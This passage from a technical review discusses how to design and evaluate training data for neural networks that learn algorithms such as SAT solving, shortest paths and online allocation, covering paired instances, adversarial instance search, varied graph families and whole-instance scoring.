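| 4 | not b or not c | b or not c |

The first two clauses force b to be true, and the third then forces c to be true. The fourth clause on the left rules out that combination, so no solution remains. On the right, the fourth clause contains b instead of its negation, so setting all three variables to true is a solution.

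Step 4 always works. The formula had a solution before the last clause was added, and that clause ruled it out, so every literal in the clause is false under that solution. Negating any one literal makes the clause true, so the solution satisfies the changed formula, and the designer gets the second label without running the solver again.

The two formulas in each pair have the same number of clauses, the same clause lengths and the same variables in each clause. A rule that uses only these features gives the same answer for both, so it is right on exactly half of the formulas. The two formulas lie on opposite sides of a boundary, as near-tie graphs do.

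NeuroSAT was trained on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables. Each test formula had 40 variables and about 1,000 literals, but the two formulas in a pair differed in only one literal. NeuroSAT classified 85% of the test formulas correctly. If the test set consisted of complete pairs, it must have got both formulas right in at least 70% of them. An LSTM that received the clauses as a list could not get above 50% accuracy, even on its training set.

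NeuroSAT was right on 96% of unsatisfiable formulas and 73% of satisfiable ones. It answered "unsatisfiable" by default and seemed to change its answer only when it had found a solution. Selsam and colleagues could read a valid solution from its node states for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, although the training labels showed only whether each formula was satisfiable.

NeuroSAT solved fewer than 10% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables when it ran for the 26 rounds used in training, and 25% when it ran for four times as many. The researchers also translated graph colouring and other problems on small random graphs into SAT. NeuroSAT solved 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable problems after 512 rounds, even though they averaged more than two and a half times as many clauses as the 40-variable formulas.

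This is substantial extrapolation in both size and structure. Selsam and colleagues don't report a network trained without the pairs, so it is unclear how much the pairs contributed.

### A shortcut that survives pairing

Selsam and colleagues also trained the NeuroSAT architecture on pairs of formulas. The unsatisfiable formula in each pair contained one of three small contradictions, each three to nine clauses long, and its satisfiable partner contained the same clauses with one literal negated. The network classified the test set with 100% accuracy, but apparently by memorising the three contradictions. The researchers don't expect it to recognise others.

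A pair of instances rules out only the shortcuts that ignore the detail changed between them. In these pairs, that detail was always part of one of three patterns, so a network could find the pattern without searching for a solution. In the original pairs, the contradiction could involve any combination of clauses.

The same idea could help against the degree-counting shortcut in graph connectivity. A designer could start with two separate triangles, A–B–C and D–E–F, remove the edges A–B and D–E, and add A–D and B–E. The result is a single ring of six nodes. A and F are now connected, but every node still has two neighbours, so a network can't distinguish the two graphs by counting degrees. The designer would have to vary the sizes and shapes of the pieces, or a network could memorise triangles just as the other network memorised contradictions.

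Labeling is the slowest part of this method in SAT, since the generator has to run a solver after each new clause. *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) avoids labels by training a network to propose values for the variables and scoring them against the formula. This check can confirm a solution but can't prove that none exists.

### Changes that leave the next step the same

A single step of an algorithm usually depends on only a small part of the input. Starting from the left of the list 2, 1, 3, bubble sort first compares 2 with 1 and swaps them. Its first step is the same on 2, 1, 5, 3, but on 2, 5, 1, 3 it compares 2 with 5 and leaves them in place.

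Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) built training instances on this principle in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*. For depth-first search, they enlarged a graph without changing the search's steps up to a chosen point. Suppose a graph has the edges 1–2, 1–3 and 2–4, and the search starts at node 1 and always moves to the lowest-numbered unvisited neighbour. It goes from 1 to 2 and then to 4, so 2 becomes the parent of 4.

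Adding nodes 5 and 6, both connected to node 4, leaves the search's path from 1 to 2 to 4 unchanged, because the search can't reach the new nodes until it has entered node 4. After that, the original search goes back to 2, while the new one moves on to 5. The training loss therefore compares the two graphs only up to the step that enters node 4. Connecting a new node to node 1 and numbering it below node 2 would have changed the search from the start, and the old steps would have been the wrong labels.

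For each node, the network computes a vector for every candidate parent. Let $r_i$ be the vector for the true parent in the original graph and $r'_j$ the vector for candidate $j$ in the enlarged graph. With $\phi$ as a measure of similarity, the main part of the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\phi(r_i,\, r'_i)}}{\sum_{j \ne i} e^{\phi(r_i,\, r'_j)}}$$

The first loss term is small when the true parent has similar vectors in both graphs and the other candidates have different ones. A second term penalises differences between the probabilities the network assigns in the two graphs. Together, these terms replace the usual loss for predicting intermediate steps.

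The researchers tested the method on 17 of the 30 CLRS algorithms, including most of those where earlier networks had done badly on larger inputs. They used Triplet-GMPNN as the base network and added reversed pointers, which link each node to the nodes that point to it. Because this addition could itself affect accuracy, they also ran a control with only the reversed pointers added. The table shows accuracy on larger inputs, averaged over three runs.

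| Algorithm | Base network | With reversed pointers | With the new loss as well | Without intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 32.1% | 49.1% | 95.2% | 68.5% |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5% | 31.4% | 76.8% | 57.6% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 46.5% | 46.3% | 72.2% | 40.8% |
| Quicksort | 70.5% | 85.7% | 93.3% | 71.6% |
| Binary search | 74.6% | 50.4% | 89.7% | 93.2% |
| Bellman–Ford | 96.7% | 95.0% | 95.5% | 93.3% |
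| Breadth-first search | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Average of all 17 | 79% | 80% | 93% | 83% |

The average gain is large, and reversed pointers explain little of it. Training on larger inputs doesn't explain it either, because the enlarged graphs had at most one node more than the largest original training graph. But the new loss and the new instances were introduced together, and these comparisons don't separate their effects. The result is evidence that the combination helps, but it doesn't show whether adding the instances to an ordinary training set would help.

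Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search did not improve. They had little room to, and the changes made for them were very simple. Bevilacqua and colleagues added a piece that was disconnected from the rest of the graph. In a network that sends messages only along edges, such a piece has no effect on the original nodes. Triplet-GMPNN sends messages between all pairs of nodes, so it can at least learn to ignore the new ones. None of these additions creates a longer chain or a closer choice between two routes.

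For sorting, the researchers added numbers to the end of each list and kept the old steps as labels. These labels remain correct for insertion sort but not for the other sorting algorithms. Heapsort, for example, begins by arranging the list as a tree in which no parent is smaller than its children. Given 3, 1, 2, it first compares 3 with its children, 1 and 2, and changes nothing. If 9 is added to the end, 9 becomes a child of 1, and heapsort starts by swapping those two.

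Heapsort still had the largest gain. The researchers allowed such approximations to keep the method simple, and they expect more exact changes to work better. The errors probably did little harm because the enlarged lists were used only to compare internal vectors, while the final answers in training remained correct. In an ordinary training set, similar errors could make the training answers wrong.

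### Searching for instances on which the network fails

Adversarial training repeatedly searches for instances on which the current network does badly and then trains the network on them. *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "adversarial" for a loss from a second network that scores the solutions a model generates. This loss does not change the training instances.

For shortest paths, the loop could work as follows:

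1. Start with a graph.
2. Change some weights or edges slightly so that the network's loss increases. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction.
3. Correct any change that breaks the rules, such as a negative weight.
4. Compute the right answer for the changed graph.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising or the changes reach a set limit.
6. Add the graph to the training set, train the network for a while, and search again with the updated network.

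The earlier network that returns 1.01 times the correct sum at every step wrongly chooses a single edge of weight 3.02 over three edges of weight 1. A search could start with a single edge of weight 3.5, where the network still chooses correctly, and lower the weight until it chooses wrongly.

The network fails only when that weight is between 3 and about 3.03. A weight drawn uniformly between 1 and 5 falls in that range less than 1% of the time, but a search that follows the loss moves towards that range. If the search continues down to 2.99, the single edge becomes the shorter route. Keeping the old label would then teach the network a wrong answer, so step 4 is necessary.

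### Keeping the label without solving the problem again

Rerunning Bellman–Ford after every change takes little compute. SAT and the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points, are NP-hard, so solving each changed instance can take too long. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Geisler, Sommer and colleagues therefore allowed only changes for which they could prove the new answer.

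They used three kinds of change for SAT:

- In a satisfiable formula with a known solution, the search can add or remove literals as long as every clause keeps a literal that the solution makes true.
- In an unsatisfiable formula, it can remove literals as long as no clause becomes empty. This only makes the clauses harder to satisfy.
- It can also add clauses to an unsatisfiable formula, because the original contradiction remains.

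Adding a literal to an unsatisfiable formula can make it satisfiable. In the example pair, adding "a" to the last clause of the unsatisfiable formula lets it be satisfied by setting all three variables to true.

For the travelling-salesman problem, they add points to an instance with a known best route. Suppose P and Q are neighbours on that route. Inserting a new point Z between them lengthens the route by

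$$d(P,Z) + d(Z,Q) - d(P,Q)$$

If this detour is shorter than the detour for any other pair of points, the best new route is the old best route with Z inserted between P and Q. This is because removing Z from any route through all the points, and joining its two neighbours directly, leaves a route at least as long as the old best one. The detour removed is also at least as long as the one between P and Q.

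For example, the best route through the corners of a square with sides of length 1 has length 4. A new point 0.1 above the middle of the bottom side adds a detour of about 0.02 between the two bottom corners. The next smallest detour, between diagonally opposite corners, is about 0.13. The new best route therefore has length of about 4.02, which we can work out without solving the problem again.

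These rules need a solved instance to start from. For problems this hard, Geisler and colleagues cite a proof that any efficient generator of correctly labelled instances covers only an easier part of the problem. Changes that preserve the label can extend that coverage but don't guarantee full coverage.

### How easily the solvers failed

Geisler and colleagues retrained NeuroSAT and attacked it by treating the presence of each literal in each clause as a number between 0 and 1. They followed the gradient for up to 500 steps, sampled 20 ordinary formulas from the result and kept the one with the highest loss.

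On satisfiable formulas with 10 to 40 variables, a single gradient step that changed at most 5% of the literals reduced accuracy from 79% to 26%. Random changes of the same size reduced it only to 74%. The full search reduced accuracy below 50% by changing 0.2% of the literals, which is two literals in a formula with 1,000.

NeuroSAT was trained on pairs of formulas that differ in a single literal, so it had to be sensitive to small changes, but it was still unreliable when an attacker chose the changes. Unsatisfiable formulas were harder to attack, as expected if the network outputs "unsatisfiable" whenever it finds no solution.

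The altered formulas were hard mainly for NeuroSAT. Glucose, a conventional solver, took about as long on the altered satisfiable formulas as on the originals, and less time on the altered unsatisfiable ones. Random search was a poor substitute for the gradient, needing an average of 9,532 attempts to match the loss of an attacked satisfiable formula at the 5% limit and 1,257 at a 1% limit.

Geisler and colleagues also attacked two travelling-salesman networks. One decides whether a route within a given length exists, and adding five points made it wrong in most cases where such a route existed. The other constructs routes, and adding five points to the original 20 made its routes more than 2% longer than the optimum. That is close to the 2.3% excess of a simple insertion rule on unaltered instances. They did not retrain either network on the added points.

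### What adversarial training did for NeuroSAT

They retrained NeuroSAT, making 60 passes through the training data and then another ten with 5% of the instances altered. For comparison, they trained a network normally on 10% more data.

| Test formulas | Normal training | 10% more data | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables, unaltered | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| 10–40 variables, randomly altered | 86.4% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
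| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0% | 49.6% | 54.0% |
| 50–100 variables, unaltered | 81.1% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| 50–100 variables, attacked | 39.4% | 37.9% | 44.4% |
| 100–300 variables | 64.4% | 65.3% | 67.0% |
| UNI3SAT, an outside benchmark | 86.0% | 85.1% | 86.9% |
| SATLIB, an outside benchmark | 66.1% | 66.2% | 63.7% |

Adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on unaltered formulas, and the gain was larger on formulas with more variables than any in training. Accuracy dropped on SATLIB, but by about as much as it varied between training runs. The ten extra passes amounted to 17% more training, while the control had 10% more data, so longer training may explain some of the smaller gains.

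The attacks still succeeded about half the time after adversarial training. The training exposed many of the network's failures but didn't remove their cause, and Geisler and colleagues suspect that the network can't represent a better solution.

They also argue that for problems with exact answers, accuracy on ordinary instances needn't fall as accuracy on altered ones rises. All the labels are correct, so a perfect solver would be right on both. This holds for a network that is large enough and trains well enough, but a particular network may still lose accuracy on one kind of instance as it improves on the other.

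### Worst cases for online allocation

An adversary can also build whole instances from scratch. *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training* (Zuzic, Wang and colleagues, 2020) does this for AdWords, a problem in which advertising slots arrive one at a time. Advertisers bid for each slot, and the algorithm must immediately assign it to one of them. That advertiser pays its bid, up to its remaining budget.

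Suppose A and B each have a budget of 100. Both bid 1 for each of the first 100 slots, and only A bids for the next 100. If A gets all the early slots, it uses up its budget and total revenue is 100. The best possible revenue, with all bids known in advance, is 200. Dividing the early slots equally leaves A with 50 to spend later, so total revenue is 150.

The competitive ratio is the revenue divided by the best possible revenue, so these two choices score 0.5 and 0.75. The best known strategy for the worst case, called MSVV, multiplies each bid by

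$$1 - e^{-s}$$

where $s$ is the fraction of the advertiser's budget that remains, and then picks the highest result. A bid of 0.6 with a full budget becomes 0.38, while a bid of 0.8 with half the budget left becomes 0.31, so the lower bid wins. When bids are small compared with budgets, MSVV always achieves a ratio of at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63, and no algorithm can guarantee more.

Kong and colleagues had earlier trained a network on input distributions that experts knew to be hard. Zuzic and colleagues recreated that approach and found that the network nearly matched MSVV on those inputs but did worse on easy random ones, which looked nothing like its training data.

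They use rock, paper, scissors to explain why a fixed set of hard inputs isn't enough and the inputs have to change as the network changes. Against an opponent who picks each move with equal probability, always playing rock does as well as any other strategy, so a player trained against that opponent has no reason to learn a balanced strategy. But an opponent who adapts can beat rock every time.

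In their method, one network allocates the slots and a second, the adversary, turns random noise into complete instances with 25 slots and five advertisers. The training repeats these steps:

1. Draw 100 instances from a store of earlier hard cases, and train the allocation network on the one with the lowest competitive ratio. Do this four times.
2. Update the adversary four times so that its instances lower the ratio further.
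3. After every 100 rounds, add one new instance to the store, chosen as the worst of 100 fresh ones and 100 stored ones.
4. At the same interval, reset the adversary to random weights and start a new search.

A standard optimisation program computes the best possible revenue for each instance, so the score is correct for anything the adversary produces.

The allocation network learned to behave much like MSVV without seeing any examples of MSVV's behaviour. It favoured the higher bid when two advertisers had equal budgets left, and the larger remaining budget when their bids were equal. On a standard family of hard instances called thick-z, it earned 17.8 out of a possible 25, compared with 18.0 for MSVV and 15.9 for Greedy, which always takes the highest bid.

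The match was weaker on larger instances. With 400 slots and 20 advertisers, the network earned 260 on thick-z, while MSVV earned 277 and Greedy 221. The network's shortfall relative to MSVV grew from about 1% to 6%.

The researchers repeated the experiment on a simpler problem, in which a skier must decide each day whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how long the season will last. The adversary was a plain search over possible season lengths. In the worst case, the trained network's cost was about 1.59 times the best possible cost, close to the theoretical optimum of 1.58.

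### How many hard instances to include

Training only on worst cases made the allocation network perform poorly on ordinary ones. Zuzic and colleagues measured this on a power-law distribution that imitates real advertising data, where Greedy is nearly optimal. They varied the share of training steps that used stored hard cases. The table gives average competitive ratios.

| Method | Ordinary, 5 advertisers | Thick-z, 5 advertisers | Ordinary, 10 advertisers | Thick-z, 10 advertisers |
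|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, no hard cases | 0.989 | 0.622 | 0.977 | 0.568 |
| Network, 5% hard cases | 0.985 | 0.687 | 0.977 | 0.667 |
| Network, 10% hard cases | 0.984 | 0.708 | 0.970 | 0.706 |
| Network, only hard cases | 0.878 | 0.714 | 0.908 | 0.685 |
| Greedy | 0.993 | 0.636 | 0.986 | 0.589 |
| MSVV | 0.939 | 0.714 | 0.956 | 0.700 |

A 10% share gave nearly all the benefit on hard instances and lowered performance by half a percentage point on ordinary instances with five advertisers. This suggests that a small share can be enough. The experiments on enriched addition and flip-flop data lacked this kind of comparison.

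Part of the conflict comes from the problem itself. MSVV also does worse than Greedy on ordinary instances, because it reserves budget for bids that may never arrive. A shortest-path network receives the whole graph as input, so learning to solve hard graphs doesn't require a more cautious strategy on easy ones. If it became less accurate on ordinary graphs, the cause would be the network's limits or too little training on those graphs.

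### Where adversarial search goes wrong

A search for high loss also finds mislabeled instances, since an accurate network has its highest loss on them. Suppose one instance in 1,000 is mislabeled and the network predicts all the others correctly. If training uses randomly chosen instances, 0.1% of them are mislabeled. If it uses only the highest-loss instance in each batch of 100, nearly 10% are, because about one batch in ten contains a mislabeled instance. The designer should therefore recompute the labels of the selected instances with the exact algorithm whenever that is computationally feasible.

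Searches also tend to find the same weakness repeatedly. In the shortest-path example, a search might find single edges of weight 3.02, 3.019 and 3.018, which all test the same choice. Zuzic and colleagues want their adversary to converge quickly on the worst instance it can find, and they rely on restarts and the store for variety. A designer could also limit how many stored instances share a structure, such as the number of edges on each competing route.

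The store also helps prevent forgetting, because the network keeps training on old failures after the search has moved on to new ones. It doesn't preserve accuracy on ordinary instances unless those stay in the training mix too.

Finally, the search may select instances that the network can't solve with any weights. A two-layer connectivity network has a capacity of 9, and an unrestricted search for high loss would tend to find graphs with longer paths. Removing such graphs helped that network generalise, so the rules in step 3 of the loop should also limit the diameter. Geisler and colleagues had a similar difficulty with NeuroSAT when training on satisfiable formulas with 5% of their literals changed made the network worse, and they had to lower the limit to 1%.

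## Using many kinds of random graphs instead of designed ones

All the methods so far depend on a person or a search program finding the cases that cause trouble. The main alternative is to draw instances at random from a wider distribution. The training set might contain graphs of many sizes and densities, along with trees, rings and grids, instead of only Erdős–Rényi graphs of one size and density. This needs no list of edge cases, and it may cover cases that nobody thought of. But the designer still has to choose which families of graphs to include, and that choice matters a great deal.

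### What a single random family can hide

The CLRS benchmark's software can generate inputs from almost any distribution, but the standard training and test sets both use Erdős–Rényi graphs. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* leaves out tasks with numerical answers because the score would depend on how a network represents numbers. For shortest paths, it scores only the predecessors, so a network can score well even if its distances are wrong.

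A high score on one family of graphs can be misleading, as in the benchmark's bridge-finding task. A bridge is an edge whose removal disconnects part of a graph. Mahdavi and colleagues' best network scored 98.7% on this task, up from about 72% in earlier work. But most bridges in the test graphs were in chains of nodes hanging off the main part of the graph, and a network could find those without checking whether another route exists.

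The researchers therefore built 1,000 pairs of graphs. In the first graph of each pair, a single edge joins two random communities, so that edge is a bridge. The second graph has another edge between the communities, so the first edge is no longer a bridge. Random guessing would get both graphs right in 25% of pairs, but the network did so in only 0.7%. A score so far below chance suggests that it usually gave the same answer for both graphs. A larger test set of Erdős–Rényi graphs would probably not have revealed this.

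### Training on eight families of graphs

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, measured how much the family of training graphs affects extrapolation. For shortest paths, they trained message-passing networks with min aggregation on 10,000 graphs from one family at a time. The training graphs had 20 to 40 nodes and weights between 1 and 5. The test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes and, in the harder version, weights up to 10. All test graphs came from a "general" family of random graphs with edge probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9.

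In a second task, networks had to find a graph's maximum degree, which is the largest number of neighbours that any of its nodes has. They trained on 5,000 graphs of 20 to 30 nodes and were tested on graphs of 50 to 100 nodes. The table shows the average percentage error on the test graphs.

| Training family | Shortest path | Maximum degree |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | 33.6% | 94.5% |
| Trees | 19.3% | 0.0% |
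| Cycles | 13.8% | 6.4% |
| Ladders | 11.6% | 11.0% |
| 4-regular (every node has four neighbours) | 0.4% | 12.5% |
| General | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Expanders (dense random graphs) | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Complete graphs | 8.9% | 0.1% |

The general family is the most varied of the eight, and it did best on both tasks. This is only partly evidence for variety, because the test graphs came from the same family and differed only in size and, in the harder version, weights. The 4-regular result is more surprising, because every node in these graphs has four neighbours, yet networks trained on them had an error of only 0.4% on test graphs with very different structures. Mahdavi and colleagues also trained a network on 4-regular graphs, and it predicted the right predecessor for 99.6% of nodes when the graphs doubled in size and for 99.4% when the number of neighbours doubled.

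For shortest paths, the error was high for both very sparse and very dense training graphs. Xu and colleagues suggest that networks learn degenerate solutions at both extremes. The sparse families offer little choice between routes. A path or a tree has only one route between any two nodes. A cycle has two, but the researchers chose source and target nodes whose shortest path had at most three edges. On a cycle of 20 nodes, the other route then has at least 17 edges and a total weight of at least 17, while the short one totals at most 15, so the route with fewer edges always has the lower weight.

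Dense graphs have many competing routes but a narrow range of distances between nodes. In a complete graph with 30 nodes and these weights, 28 two-edge routes connect any two nodes, and more than 99% of distances are below 4. Training on such graphs gives a network few examples of longer distances.

The poor result for paths seems to conflict with the results Nerem and colleagues got from designed path sets, which also have no competing routes. But the two experiments differ too much to show whether designed paths are better than random ones. Nerem and colleagues used a sparsity penalty, which left few other rules the network could learn, while Xu and colleagues used only a very weak penalty on squared weights. The tasks and network outputs also differed.

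These experiments did not test long chains, because every test answer was a path of at most three edges. They show that choosing the right family can matter more than the number of families. The general family did well on both tasks, but otherwise the best choice depended on the task. Training on trees gave no measurable error on maximum degree but 19.3% error on shortest paths, and 4-regular graphs showed the opposite pattern.

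### Why training graphs must vary in independent directions

Xu and colleagues explain part of this pattern with the neural tangent kernel. They prove that the output of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along any direction away from the training data. In experiments on ordinary networks, the output outside the training range was almost perfectly straight along more than 96% of the directions they measured. Such a network can only extrapolate functions that are close to linear outside that range.

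Min aggregation helps partly because the small networks inside each node only have to learn the sum $d_u + w_{uv}$, which is linear. A version that used sums instead of minima had an error of 6.1% on graphs like those in training and 43.8% on graphs outside that distribution.

Learning even a linear function requires the right training data. If the target is $y = x$ and every training input is positive, the function ReLU($x$) fits the data perfectly but returns 0 for every negative number. If one input is always 0.1 in training, the data contain no information about how the answer depends on it. Xu and colleagues prove that $2d$ well-chosen examples are enough to learn a linear function of $d$ inputs, one in each of $d$ perpendicular directions and one in each opposite direction. A large random sample is also enough if its distribution covers every direction. When the researchers left out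 some directions, the error rose sharply.

For maximum degree, they prove a similar condition on the training graphs. Let $g$ and $g'$ be a graph's largest and smallest degrees, and let $N$ and $N'$ be the numbers of nodes that have them. When all nodes have the same features, the prediction of their one-layer network amounts to a weighted sum of four quantities:

$$a\,g + b\,g' + c\,gN + d\,g'N'$$

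The right answer is $g$, so training must set $a$ to 1 and the other three weights to 0. Each training graph provides one equation for these four unknowns. The theorem requires the training graphs' lists of four quantities to span all four dimensions, which means four of the equations must be independent.

| Graph | $g$ | $g'$ | $gN$ | $g'N'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle of 20 nodes | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
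| Cycle of 30 nodes | 2 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| Star with three leaves | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Star with four leaves | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Two joined nodes with two leaves each | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Two joined nodes, one with three leaves and one with two | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

On cycles, the first two quantities are always equal, and so are the last two. A network that returned the smallest degree would therefore be right on every cycle, and adding more cycles to the training set would not change that. The four trees at the bottom of the table satisfy the condition by themselves, although none has more than seven nodes. The theorem therefore requires variety in the right quantities, and a small designed set can provide it just as well as a large random one.

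The correct answer is always 2 on path graphs, and a network that always output 2 would have an error of about 94% on the test graphs. The networks trained on paths had an error of 94.5%, so they may have learned little more than to output 2.

Results on complete graphs show that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. All nodes in a complete graph have the same degree, so returning the smallest degree would also be right on every training graph. Networks trained on these graphs still had an error of only 0.1%, so they learned the right rule rather than a wrong one that fitted equally well.

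### More graphs or more varied ones

The easiest way to get more variety is to draw a larger sample from the same distribution. As noted in the first section, Mahdavi and colleagues got higher average accuracy with 100,000 training instances than with 1,000, but other settings changed too, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training set size. They also report accuracy at both sizes for a network that sends messages between all pairs of nodes, on seven tasks in which the order of the nodes matters. This comparison is closer, although some training settings still differ.

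| Task | 1,000 instances | 100,000 instances | 100,000 with random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 15.3% | 15.1% | 25.3% |
| Maximum subarray | 21.7% | 23.8% | 49.0% |
| Shortest paths in graphs without cycles | 97.2% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| String matching | 4.4% | 11.5% | 7.1% |
| Matrix chain order | 78.1% | 65.2% | 91.5% |
| Topological sort | 72.0% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Breadth-first search | 99.5% | 99.9% | 100% |
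| Average | 55.5% | 54.9% | 63.2% |

On these tasks, training on a hundred times more data didn't raise the average. The last column shows the effect of varying one feature. The evenly spaced numbers that normally mark the nodes' positions get closer together as graphs grow. In half of the training graphs, the researchers replaced these numbers with random ones in the same order, so the network couldn't rely on a fixed spacing. That raised the average by about eight percentage points. Across all 24 tasks, the gain for their main message-passing network was smaller, from 69.2% to 71.1%.

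Mahdavi and colleagues used random positions to vary the spacing because they had found that the network depended on it. They suggest that drawing training graphs from many different distributions could also help, but leave this to later work.

In *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022) randomised the density and size of their training graphs. They combined this with several other improvements, so the effect of the added variety is hard to isolate. A calculation for 16-node Erdős–Rényi graphs shows the effect that changing density alone can have.

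| Edge probability | Pairs of nodes more than two edges apart or not connected | Chance that the whole graph is a path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 0.2 | 45% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.125 | 70% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The shortcut from the first section answers 1 if two nodes share an edge and 2 otherwise. It is almost always right at an edge probability of one half, but wrong for 45% of pairs at 0.2. Training on graphs with several edge probabilities would therefore quickly penalise the shortcut, even if nobody had anticipated it. Path graphs are also much more common at lower edge probabilities, but even at 0.125, where they are most likely, only about one graph in four million is a path.

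### Choosing a family by its distance from the target

Georgiev, Lió and colleagues (*Beyond Erdos-Renyi*, 2023) tested a leading model on different graph families and concluded that the field relies too heavily on Erdős–Rényi graphs to assess generalisation. They found that it was not easy to get one network to work on every target family. They also found that, when a network is meant for a single known target family, a measure of distance between graphs can help to select the training family.

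They based their measure on the Tree Mover's Distance, which Chuang and Jegelka (2022) developed for message-passing networks in *Tree Mover's Distance*. Each node in such a network receives information from its neighbours, then from their neighbours, and so on, and these connections form a tree. The distance between two graphs is found by matching the trees of one with those of the other so that the total difference between matched trees is as small as possible. If the trees are similar, the network processes similar information on both graphs. A designer could compute this distance between the target graphs and samples from several candidate families, and train on the closest family.

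A small distance doesn't guarantee that the same rule works on both graphs. The ring of six nodes and the two separate triangles from the previous section have identical trees if the nodes have no distinguishing features, so their distance is zero. But all nodes in the ring are connected, and those in different triangles are not. The method also requires a sample of the target graphs, so it can't help with inputs that nobody has anticipated. It is most useful when that sample is too small to train on or the target graphs are too large.

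### What variety leaves out

Wider sampling makes an edge case common only if some family in the mixture often produces it. If path graphs are one of eight equally likely families, one training graph in eight is a path, compared with one in four million when random graphs are sampled at the density most likely to produce paths. But someone has to know that paths matter before adding them, so choosing families is a coarse form of design.

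Varying the structure of the graphs also doesn't change the kinds of numbers in them. If weights are drawn from a continuous range, zero-weight edges and exact ties between separate routes have probability zero in every family of graphs. Near-ties are uncommon. When two separate routes each have two edges with random weights between 0 and 1, their lengths differ by less than 0.001 about once in 750 comparisons, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. To make such cases common, the designer has to change how the weights are drawn.

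The accuracy figures in this section come from small networks trained between 2020 and 2023, but newer test environments give designers more control over the distribution. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) turns the 30 CLRS algorithms into text for language models and can generate examples from any input distribution. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces a shortest-path environment that tests new maps separately from longer problems, and reports strong transfer to new maps. Random sampling easily provides many different maps, but varied maps do not make up for a lack of long routes.

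None of these studies compares a varied random set with a designed set of the same size. Xu and colleagues used equally many graphs from each family, but none of the families was designed around edge cases. The closest comparison is the search experiment by Saparov and colleagues, in which training on a balanced set worked far better than training on an equally large random one. But the random graphs all came from a single generator that gave each node few connections. A mixture of many families might have narrowed the gap, but only if it included graphs with two long branches of similar length.

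Equal size is also hard to define here. The 18 graphs that Nerem and colleagues designed for two rounds of Bellman–Ford have 71 nodes that the source can reach, while 10,000 random graphs of 20 to 40 nodes have about 300,000 nodes. Eighteen random graphs are too few to vary much, and 10,000 designed graphs would mostly repeat the same cases with different numbers. A useful comparison would therefore be to train the same network, with the same penalty, on both kinds of set at several sizes.

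## Checking whether the designed set taught the algorithm

Training error can't show whether a network has learned the algorithm, as Nerem and colleagues found with their one-layer networks, so the designer needs to test the network on instances kept out of training. A sensible order is to hold out whole families of edge cases, then change one property of the instances at a time, score complete answers as well as single nodes, repeat the training from several random starts, and finally run the network many times in a row.

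### Holding out whole families

Suppose the designer's list has five families of edge cases: zero weights, exact ties, near-ties, unreachable nodes and long paths. Holding out a few near-tie graphs tests whether the network can handle new near-ties, but not how it handles families missing from the list.

To estimate how the network will handle edge cases that nobody thought of, the designer can train five more networks, leaving a different one of the five families of edge cases out of each training set, and test each network on the family it missed. If a network that never saw an exact tie handles ties correctly, it has probably learned something more general than the listed cases. If it fails, the training set needs that family, and edge cases that nobody thought of may well cause failures too. Liu and colleagues did not run this test in their flip-flop experiments.

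If the model fails on a family of inputs and the designer adds that family to the training set, the family is no longer a fair test. At least one family should therefore stay unused until the design is final.

### Changing one property at a time

For a network trained on 16-node graphs with weights between 0 and 1, the tests could be as follows.

| Test | Nodes | Structure | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
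| Baseline | 16 | As in training | 0–1 |
| Size | 64 | As in training | 0–1, scaled down if distances grow |
| Structure | 16 | Trees, grids, rings | 0–1 |
| Value range | 16 | As in training | 0–10 |
| Combination | 64 | Trees, grids, rings | 0–10 |

Larger graphs can have longer distances, so the size test may need smaller weights to keep the value range the same. The combined test is still necessary because some networks fail only when size and structure change together.

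*GraphBench* (2025) has 21 datasets for seven graph algorithms, each at three levels of difficulty. Its test graphs are larger than its training graphs and come from a different distribution. It reports strong baseline performance but imperfect extrapolation to both larger sizes and new distributions. If a test changes size and distribution at once, we can't tell from the score which change caused the errors.

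### Scoring whole instances

If a network gets each node right with probability $p$, and errors on different nodes are independent, it gets a whole graph of $n$ nodes right with probability $p^n$.

| Nodes right | 16-node graphs entirely right | 100-node graphs | 1,000-node graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

Real errors are rarely independent. A network that gets 99% of nodes right on 100-node graphs might make one error in every graph, so that no graph is entirely right, or get every node wrong in one graph out of 100, so that 99% of graphs are entirely right. Node accuracy and whole-graph accuracy together show whether the errors are spread out or concentrated in a few graphs, which the designer can inspect.

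Work on mazes has long used the stricter score. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) trained networks to draw the route through an image of a maze and counted a solution as correct only if every pixel was right. Pixel accuracy would have been a poor measure because most pixels are not on the route. If the route covers 17 of the 81 pixels in a 9 × 9 maze, a blank answer gets 79% of the pixels right.

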